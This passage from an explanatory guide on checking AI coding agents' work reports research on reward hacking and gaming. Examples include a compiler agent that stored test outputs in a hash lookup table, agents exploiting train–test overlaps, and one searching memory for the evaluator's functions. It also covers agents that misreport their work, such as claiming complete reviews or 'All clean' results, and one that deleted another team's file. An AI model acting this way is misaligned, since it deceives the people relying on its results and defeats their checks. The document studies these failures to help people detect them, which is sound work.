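Instructions had much less effect in the experiment closest to a metric ratchet. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) had seven agents improve a prediction program in a loop modelled on autoresearch, with a read-only evaluator. The shortcuts were in the data. In one task, the same sources (customers, for example) appear in both the training data and the visible test. An agent can look up a customer's earlier results instead of learning a general pattern, but this fails on the held-out data, where all the customers are new.

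Without a warning, this isn't clearly gaming, since the agent can't know that the real job involves new customers. Runs with an added rule that warned against such overlaps and other shortcuts are therefore more informative. Agents still used shortcuts in 54% of these runs, compared with 60% without the rule. GPT-5.4 improved most, from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro got worse, from 51% to 59%. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

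Most of the agents noticed the shortcuts but didn't necessarily see them as a problem. In the runs where DeepSeek used a shortcut, it called it a successful strategy 78% of the time and questioned its validity 1% of the time. A general rule against invalid methods won't stop an agent that thinks its method is valid.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid solution files and exploitable bugs in simple games. Forbidding agents to use them lowered the rate of exploitation for all five models, but not to zero for all of them. The rate also tended to rise as the games got harder, which is a concern for a ratchet because the easy improvements usually come first, leaving the harder ones for later.

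The instructions that worked best described a specific act or what to do when two requirements conflicted. They also applied to tasks where the contradiction was obvious. In BaitBench, the agent had to recognize that the shortcut was invalid while its instructions still described the goal as simply getting the lowest error. Prasad and colleagues also tested an older generation of models, so their study doesn't rule out that a clearer instruction would work in a loop with newer ones.

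For the Quran task, a good instruction might be: "Don't write rules that apply to a single recording. If no general rule fixes a failure, leave it and list it in the report." This tells the agent which shortcut to avoid and gives it an acceptable way to stop. The list would also be useful, since a case that no general rule can fix may have a wrong answer in the data.

An instruction like this should be used alongside the technical protections. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026) combines them in an autoresearch loop that looks for faster ways to calculate the stable shape of a molecule. The instructions forbid the agent to change the evaluator or write special cases for molecules it recognizes. A remote evaluator does the scoring and alone determines whether a calculation has met the required accuracy. A candidate must pass a validity check before it goes on to a separate set of molecules.

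## Checking whether a rising score means better work

Locking the evaluator and hiding the answers make metric gaming harder, but a person still has to check whether these measures worked. The gap (the visible score minus the held-out score) can show this during the run. The Quran studies measured it once, at the end. Measuring it at intervals also shows roughly when the agent's changes stopped helping, so the person knows which version to go back to.

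### Reading the two scores together

Suppose an agent is writing a program that reads suppliers' invoices, and the score is the share of invoices on which the program gets every field right. The company has 600 invoices with known answers and splits them at random into three sets of 200. The agent can test its work on the first set. After every 20 experiments, the harness scores the best version so far on the second set and shows the result only to the person. Nobody uses the third set until the end.

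| Experiments | Visible score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 40% | 1 |
| 20 | 63% | 60% | 3 |
| 40 | 79% | 72% | 7 |
| 60 | 88% | 74% | 14 |
| 80 | 94% | 74% | 20 |
| 100 | 98% | 69% | 29 |

Up to experiment 40, the held-out score rises by 32 points, so the program is clearly getting better even though the gap grows from 1 point to 7. A growing gap alone is therefore no reason to stop. Over the next 40 experiments, the visible score rises by 15 points and the held-out score by only 2 points, which is four invoices. The agent has begun to add rules for the layouts of particular suppliers in its own set. Then it adds a rule that takes the last number on the page as the total. This fixes a few visible invoices and breaks others, and the held-out score drops by 5 points.

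A drop of 5 points could be chance, since each held-out score has a standard error of about 3 points. But both versions were tested on the same 200 invoices, so the person can compare the results invoice by invoice. Say the new version fails on 14 invoices that the old one got right, and succeeds on 4 that the old one got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

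A reasonable rule is to stop when the visible score keeps rising but two held-out checks in a row show no clear improvement. That would end this run at experiment 80, and the person would keep the version from experiment 60, which has the same held-out score with fewer special rules. Even if nobody had looked until experiment 100, the person would still roll back to that version. They would report its score on the third set, because they used the second set to choose it.

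The size of the gap means little unless you know how the held-out tests were chosen. With a random split, the gap should start near zero, so any later growth comes from fitting the visible set. If the held-out tests are harder or cover something extra, the gap will exist from the first version. Carlini's compiler had a 14.5-point gap mainly because the held-out tests included invalid programs, which its agents had never had to reject.

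Before restarting the agent from an older version, it's worth removing the gamed code from its log and starting a fresh session. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Most agents copied a cheat from the record, even when it was labelled as rejected. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat then cheated 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for those who hadn't. These results may not apply fully to an agent rereading its own log, but starting a fresh session takes little effort.

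### What SpecBench measured

SpecBench, which Weco AI released in May 2026, applies the same diagnostic to large programming jobs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating system, with reference solutions from about 1,500 lines of code to 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and the visible tests.

Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a held-out test requires all three in one query. According to the specification, people will use the software this way, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. They are also possible to pass, since a reference solution passes both sets.

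Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 trials with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source tool paired with models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. Visible scores were close to the maximum in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two. Weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out tests, so visible scores would have been little help in choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one.

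Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, where the program passed every visible test and no held-out one. Zhao and colleagues also fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed. The line rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (28 according to the abstract).

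They suggest that large programs have many more connections between parts than single-feature tests can cover. This is plausible, but the fit has an R² of only 0.21, so code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Some of the large tasks also have few held-out tests. The SQL database has 11, so each one counts for 9 points, and a few chance failures can produce a very large gap. The fitted line is good evidence that long jobs need held-out tests, but it predicts the gap on any particular job poorly.

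### The compiler that memorized its tests

The most extreme result came from Codex on the C compiler task. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, the standard compiler already on the machine, and stored their output in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computes a hash (a short code like a checksum) of the source code it receives, looks up the hash in the table, and produces a program that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests.

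Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines:

| Version | Visible score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |

The search method selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher. A metric ratchet would also have kept the lookup table, and would then have required every later change to beat 97%. The real compiler was unfinished, but it could compile unseen programs, and further work could have improved it.

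A simple test would have exposed the lookup table without any held-out programs. Adding a blank line at the end of a C program doesn't change what the program does, but it changes the hash, so the lookup fails. A person can make small edits like this to the visible tests before each check and see whether the score drops.

The jump from 53% to 97% was also a reason to suspect the score. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), real solutions to a cloud-scheduling task reached scores of about 0.01, while solutions that cheated typically exceeded 0.015. One of them searched memory for the evaluator's functions to score several candidates itself and submit the best. The researchers discarded every solution above 0.015. In ordinary work, a fixed cap could reject a real breakthrough, so it's safer to have someone read the code whenever the score jumps.

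### Search methods, longer runs and extra tests

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of running the agent:

- Linear refinement improves one version repeatedly and returns the last.
- Best-so-far selection, modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch, also works along a single line but returns the version with the highest visible score.
- AIDE, a tree search, keeps several branches and usually extends the most promising one.

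No method was best for every agent. Claude Code had nearly the same gap with all three. Codex had its highest held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with best-so-far selection, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Three of SpecBench's four authors also wrote the paper that introduced AIDE, which Weco AI develops, so they had an interest in the comparison. The results don't obviously favour AIDE, though, and the lookup table came from an AIDE run.

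Longer runs didn't close the gap either. The typical gap grew late in the run with AIDE and linear refinement, and stayed flatter but above zero with best-so-far selection. A metric ratchet also keeps the best version so far, so this result is mildly encouraging, since it shows that a ratchet doesn't always widen the gap. But because a ratchet's visible score never falls, the gap can shrink only if the held-out score rises faster than the visible one.

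To narrow the gap, Zhao and colleagues showed the agent some tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. They think the extra tests help when the agent could have done the work but had no reason to, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for it. The compiler agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands in code whose parts depended heavily on one another.

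That explanation may be right, but the evidence is weak. With 11 held-out tests, a fall of 26 points amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler, AIDE runs had gaps from 0 to 99 points, so chance could account for much of a 25-point change.

The gap is also a bad way to compare test suites. If a program passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones, the gap is 35 points. Adding harder visible tests might lower the visible score to 80%, and the gap would fall to 20 points even though the program hasn't changed. To find out whether new tests helped, the person should compare held-out scores.

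### Faster kernels that didn't speed up training

An earlier study by the same group, included in the SpecBench paper, looked at optimization, where the score has no natural maximum. It covered two kinds of task:

- In 43 tasks, agents sped up GPU kernels, which are small programs that each do one calculation on a graphics processor. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the real test was how fast a whole model trained with the new kernel in place.
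- In ten tasks, agents improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. They could see their scores on a few cases, and the real test used the full set.

The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, with 100 steps per run. In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs, the visible score improved but the real score didn't. The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

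Zhao and colleagues count every such case as reward hacking, which is too broad. Some of the kernels did take shortcuts, such as switching off calculations that training needs. But an honest kernel can also fail this test. If a kernel accounts for a fraction f of the training time and becomes s times faster, the whole of training becomes faster by a factor of:

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If the kernel takes 1% of the training time, doubling its speed cuts training time by only 0.5%. Ordinary variation in timing could hide that improvement, and the study would then label the kernel a hack. The person still gains little from the faster kernel, so the study's result is a good reason to measure the whole job, but it is weak evidence of how often agents cheat.

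*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used stricter checks, comparing kernels with a faster baseline and testing them on hidden inputs. Of the 453 kernels that still showed a speedup, a code audit by two language models led to six confirmed hacks. The audit covered only kernels that had passed these checks, so the figure doesn't contradict the earlier study's much higher rate. The audit result suggests that a fair baseline and hidden tests leave few hacks for a reviewer to find.

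More optimization doesn't have to lead to more hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used the same kernel test on a series of agents, each a rewritten version of an earlier one. The process selected agents by a numeric grade, which could have favoured those that hacked the test, but later agents hacked less often on 38 combinations of kernel and model that the process hadn't used. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites were responsible.

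Asking the agent to check itself was less reliable. In the earlier kernel study, some agents sometimes had to review their history for signs of hacking. When the review had a 15% chance of happening after each step, the hacking rate on kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. It didn't fall when the chance was 10% or 20%, so the drop at 15% looks like luck. A review after every improvement lowered the rate on kernels to 59.1% but raised it on the algorithm tasks from 44.1% to 64.8%.

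### Is "reward hacking" the right name?

SpecBench calls the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap" and treats any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the tests. But when Zhao and colleagues read samples of the code, they rarely found deliberate exploits. Most of the failures in those samples came from parts that didn't work together or from missed edge cases.

One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for joining, grouping and filtering. Each piece worked on its own, but the pieces didn't share information about columns, so the grouping code couldn't find a column that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues agree that this isn't deliberate hacking.

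The best argument for calling this reward hacking is that the term doesn't require intent. The visible score improved more than the software did, and a failed combined query is a problem for the customer whatever the cause.

But the gap doesn't show that optimizing for the visible tests caused the failure. Combined features are harder to get right than single ones, so a programmer who had never seen either set of tests would probably also do worse on the held-out tests. To separate the two causes, we would need to compare these agents with agents that worked from the specification alone. Without that comparison, growth in the gap during a run is better evidence of gaming than its size at the end. In SpecBench, the gap does grow somewhat, but it is already present in the early steps.

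The name also matters because the two problems have different remedies. A lookup table needs a clear rule against memorizing tests. The database needs tests that combine features, and perhaps an instruction to design the shared parts first. "Gap" is a good name for the measurement, and "metric gaming" is best kept for cases where someone has found the shortcut in the code.

Researchers can also look for gaming directly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted exploits in command-line tasks so that a program could detect whether an agent had used one. With this method, researchers don't have to infer gaming from a gap between scores, but they miss any shortcut that nobody planted.

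In some settings, deliberate exploits are not rare. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Agents under a metric ratchet get much the same message. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. The model often presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

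Difficulty probably explains part of the variation. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write GPU kernels, found that hacking typically appeared when the task was too hard for the model. A small model often just called the existing code it was supposed to replace. When a model can't write a working kernel, only fake ones earn reward, so training reinforces them. A ratchet can have the same effect without training. If the agent can't find a real improvement, the only changes left to keep are lucky or gamed ones.

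### Four ways a metric can fail

Goodhart's law covers several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, and each needs a different response:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example in agent work | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck | An algorithm that happens to suit the few visible cases | Use more cases, and expect a smaller real gain |
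| Extremal | The metric tracks the goal at ordinary scores but not at extreme ones | A database that passes every single-feature test and fails on combinations | Add tests for what is missing, or stop earlier |
| Causal | Raising the metric doesn't affect the goal, although the two used to go together | Careful teams have high test coverage and few bugs, so a manager orders more coverage and gets tests that check nothing | Choose a metric that improves only when the goal does |
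| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim exploits the metric | The lookup-table compiler | Hide some tests, restrict access and read the code |

The regressional variant is the mildest. If true quality and luck vary by the same amount and both follow a normal distribution, then on average half of any lead in the score is real, so the version with the highest score is still the best choice. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, recommends using a second measure with independent errors to estimate the true value. Held-out tests provide such a measure.

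The lookup table belongs under the adversarial variant because an agent used it to raise the score in response to an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant would call it causal if a manager had raised the score by directly changing the number. They call the agent's version a cobra effect, after a story from colonial India in which the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

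In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not analyze cases where a model manipulates the metric, because the models it studied weren't capable enough to do so. It warned that its results might not hold for models that could, which plainly include coding agents.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant may not be what Goodhart meant. Several categories can also occur in one run. The invoice program probably gained some of its visible score from luck and the rest from rules that fitted only the visible set.

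A more practical distinction is between a held-out score that stalls and one that falls. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these cases weak and strong. Pushing the metric further doesn't help the goal in the weak case and harms it in the strong case. The paper proves that which one occurs depends on how often the metric is wrong by a very large amount. If such errors are extremely rare, even a very high score is unlikely to come from error alone. If they are more common, a long search will eventually find one, and the highest-scoring version may be terrible.

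Small timing errors rarely make a bad program look excellent, but a lookup table can add dozens of points at once. Removing the few exploits that could greatly raise the score is therefore more urgent than removing every small source of error.

### How often current models cheat

Newer models have since replaced those used by the agents in SpecBench. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which measures how often more recent agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

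| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

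Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than metric gaming. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file another team was using, which is closer to breaking an unstated constraint than to gaming a metric. The test also doesn't measure whether the parts of a large program work together, so a model with a cheating rate of 0.8% could still have a large gap on a task like SpecBench's database.

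A low rate can also add up over a long loop. If each of 100 proposals had an independent 0.8% chance of containing a cheat, the chance of at least one would be 55%. At 4.1% per proposal, it would be 98%. Gray Swan's figures are for whole runs on its own scenarios, so the risk per proposal could be much lower or higher. But even one successful cheat matters, because the ratchet will keep it.

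## Deciding whether the finished work is acceptable

An agent that never cheats can still report unfinished work as done. People often read only its final message closely, so checking starts there.

### What "all tests pass" claims

When an agent reports that "all tests pass," it is claiming that it ran the tests on the final code and they passed, and that the tests cover what the person asked for. Rerunning the tests checks only the first claim, because a suite that covers only half of the request will pass again.

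Both claims fail in practice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies real conversations between developers and agents. One agent hid all of a code checker's output except a summary showing how many files the tool had checked and that it had fixed none. The agent then told the user that the code was "All clean." The summary showed that the checker had run, but not that it had found no problems, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent tested a plugin only against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next try.

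Yang and colleagues also compared 435 randomly sampled reports with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Some of these claims are small errors, such as a wrong count of files, so the share of reports in which agents falsely claimed to have finished the work is probably lower. But in a separate collection of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work achieved, while only 13% misdescribed a measurement, action or check.

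Long, tedious jobs can produce much higher rates. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and recorded which files each agent opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers designed these jobs to make thorough reading hard, so ordinary tasks may have lower rates.

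The problem was already known in 2025, when OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing these claims by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested were released after that change, yet they still did not disclose the gap in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

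An accurate report of passing tests can still be weak evidence if the agent wrote the tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Knowing that the agent's tests passed therefore barely changes the odds that the hidden tests will pass.

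Rigged tests don't seem to be the usual cause of false claims of completion. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined 504 steps of work by four coding agents. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and an agent's version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed. The study still confirmed a few false claims.

### Taking the decision away from the agent

An agent's decision to submit work is weak evidence that the work is right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work every time but solved the problem only 44% of the time. Asking the agent whether it's sure doesn't help much, because the process that produced the mistake also produces its reply.

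A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, such as when the agent tries to finish. If the hook runs the tests and they fail, the harness sends the output back to the agent and the loop continues. The first part of the decision then doesn't depend on the agent, which can't forget the check or misreport its result. The agent must not be able to modify the hook's script or the evaluator, and the loop still needs a limit on attempts.

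A hook can catch only the failures that its tests detect. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counted 184 failed requests where the agent's last test run had passed and the agent then claimed success. In 93 of them, the passing tests were the project's own suite, so a hook that ran the suite would probably have accepted the work.

A clean rerun goes further than a hook by starting from a fresh copy of the delivered code on a machine the agent hasn't used. This exposes missing files, reused results, and settings that exist only on the agent's machine. The copy should come from wherever the agent was supposed to deliver the work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository, and reported "Done." Rerunning the tests in the agent's own folder would have missed the mistake, because they would have passed again.

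A separate reviewer, human or AI, can check the claims that no test covers. Yang and colleagues built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the same records and just asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. The checker probably did better because it looked for specific kinds of error found in earlier reports, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reason. Because it still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, it can show a person which claims to examine but shouldn't approve the work by itself.

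### Would a maintainer merge it?

Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers decide what goes into an open-source project. The four reviewed 296 AI-written changes for issues in SWE-bench Verified without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The agents that wrote the changes used five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

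Maintainers disagree with each other, so some rejections depend more on the reviewer than on the code. To estimate this effect, METR had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets a corrected score of 50%.

Before the correction, the average merge rate was 35 percentage points below the average test score. After it, the gap was 24 points, and maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

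The correction rests on only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. METR's averages imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would merge about 23%. Dividing that 23% by 0.55 would put the gap between the pass rate and the corrected merge rate at about 16 points, and dividing it by 0.81 would put the gap at about 30. The gap is substantial either way, but its size is less certain than the published figure suggests.

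The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests:

- the change didn't solve the problem
- it broke other code
- the code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions

The most common reason for failure depended on the model. Claude Opus 4 produced only slightly more acceptable changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its failures were only in code quality, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. These reasons call for different responses from a reviewer. Bad style may need one more round of edits, but if a change passes the tests without solving the problem, the tests are missing something.

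METR's main caveat is that the agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to review, which human contributors usually can. The human-written changes were the versions that projects had merged, so many had probably already been revised in response to review. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. Some conditions favoured the agents, such as METR telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The 24 points shouldn't be read as an estimate for the much newer models now available.

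An earlier METR study suggested the same thing, with much less evidence. In METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes, four of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation problems. Even if half of all passing changes were good enough to merge, a sample of four would include no mergeable changes about 6% of the time, so this result alone couldn't show that passing changes were rarely usable.

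### When the tests reject correct work

Tests can also fail work that does everything the request asked for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

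The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. In a problem from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct solution that uses any other name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three, because the original programmer had fixed all three in one change.

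METR seems to have found a lower rate of faulty tests than OpenAI. Its 31 failed changes covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid work for only one of those issues. The two results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are more likely to turn up. OpenAI also counted tests that could reject correct work, while METR counted correct work that the tests had actually rejected.

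OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that incomplete work can pass. When work fails a held-out test, the reviewer should therefore check that the request required the behavior being tested before sending the work back.

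### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark around the question METR had asked. More than 20 maintainers created tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that the maintainer lists blockers, which are requirements a change must meet to be merged, along with lesser points of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other change scores the weighted share of all the points it meets.

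Several of the checks would also be useful in ordinary review. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, since a test that passed before the fix can't show that the fix works. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, to avoid failures like the pylint one. Task authors also test the grading by trying to pass it with a deliberately bad solution and by trying to write a valid solution that it wrongly rejects.

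Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026) keeps most of this method but has larger tasks and more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting conditions that the agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the agent should fix it in both places.

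| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Points lower than on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. These scores are not merge rates, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for quality. At least 49.1% of the model's changes cleared every blocker, and possibly many more.

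A blocker can also reflect one maintainer's preferences. In a task from the first version, the agent had to print all warnings through a new function. Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but the change failed because a later edit to the function could send the first line to a different place from the rest. No ordinary test would have caught this, and another maintainer might have accepted it. Standards vary outside open source too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

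### A procedure for accepting work

It is best to order the checks from least to most time-consuming for a person, so that nobody spends an hour reading code that doesn't run.

1. Rerun the required checks on a fresh copy of the delivered code. If they fail, return the work without reading further.
2. Run the held-out tests. A large gap between the visible and held-out scores is a reason to read more of the code.
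3. Read the riskiest changes in full and a random sample of the others.
4. Go through the definition of done line by line and find the evidence for each condition. Check that the evidence belongs to this version. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version.
5. Accept the work, return it with specific faults to fix, or discard it.

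A random sample usually catches widespread problems but often misses rare ones. If 4 of 40 changed files contain a fault, a random sample of 10 has a 70% chance of including at least one of them. If only one file is faulty, the chance is 25%. Step 3 therefore treats risky files separately.

Returning the work makes sense when the faults are specific and the overall design is sound. If the design is wrong, or so many of the agent's claims turn out to be false that the reviewer has to check everything, it usually takes less effort to discard the work and start again with a better definition of done.

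### Reviewing the faster test suite

Take the earlier job of cutting a test suite from 14 minutes to 7 and giving the tests one shared login routine. After five hours, the agent reports that the suite takes 5 minutes 50 seconds, all 1,240 tests pass, and the old login routines are gone. The build maintainer reviews the work:

| Step | What the maintainer finds | Maintainer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Five fresh runs take between 6:10 and 6:25. The agent's faster time came from reusing saved results, but the suite is still within the limit. | 5 minutes |
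| Held-out tests | The ten old bugs named in the definition still make tests fail. The maintainer also puts back five older bugs that the agent didn't know about, and the suite misses one, which stopped people with accented names from logging in. | 15 minutes |
| Reading | The shared routine marks the user as logged in without opening the login page. A sample of 10 other files looks fine. | 40 minutes |
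| Definition of done | The work meets every line. | 10 minutes |
| Decision | Return the work, with a new condition that tests of logging in must use the real login page. | 5 minutes |

The agent hasn't broken any rule, because the definition didn't require any tests to use the login page. Skipping that page is a reasonable way to speed up tests of other features. The maintainer keeps the work, because adding one condition to the definition fixes the problem and the rest is sound.

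The second version of the suite takes up to 6 minutes 50 seconds and catches all 15 bugs. The agent now knows about the accented names, so the maintainer tries three more old bugs, and the suite catches those too. This round takes 25 minutes, including another rerun and a look at the new login code. The maintainer accepts the work after a total of 100 minutes of review, which is worthwhile if the job would have taken a person two days.

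Reviewing an agent's work on a small change can take as much time as the agent saved. In METR's 2025 study, the original tasks took people 1.3 hours on average, and METR estimated that the agent's changes that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of repair. If review took more than 52 minutes, writing the change by hand would have been quicker. The estimate is rough and the model is old, but anyone can make the same comparison with their own times before giving an agent a small job.

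## Assigning work that has no adequate metric

The build maintainer could judge the faster test suite in 100 minutes because most of what the team wanted could be counted: minutes, tests and old bugs. If the team lead had asked for code that is easier to work with, no command could have measured the result, and a ratchet on a related metric, such as function length, might have made the code worse.

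### Why some work has no good metric

| What makes it hard to measure | Engineering example | Tempting number | What the number misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality is a matter of judgment | The design of a codebase | Imports between files | Whether a connection has a good reason to exist |
| Results come late | Maintainability, or how easy the code will be to change | Warnings from a code checker | What next year's changes will cost |
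| Criteria conflict | Splitting up a long file | Lines per file | How many pieces a reader must now follow |
| The goal is to find the right question | Choosing a research direction | Experiments finished | Whether any of them was worth running |

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) contains real cases of the first three. Its author had AI rebuild an internal dashboard, then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to report on the design using counts of imports and calls. The model listed one component as a major problem, but the author had deliberately included it to create and connect the others. The counts were correct, but they couldn't show that so many connections were appropriate for that component.

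The author discovered the worst maintainability problem only when changing how users pick a date range, which required the AI to edit more than 40 files. The criteria conflicted in the web pages, where limits on file and function length led to some useful splitting, but also to chains of ever smaller components passing long lists of values to one another.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

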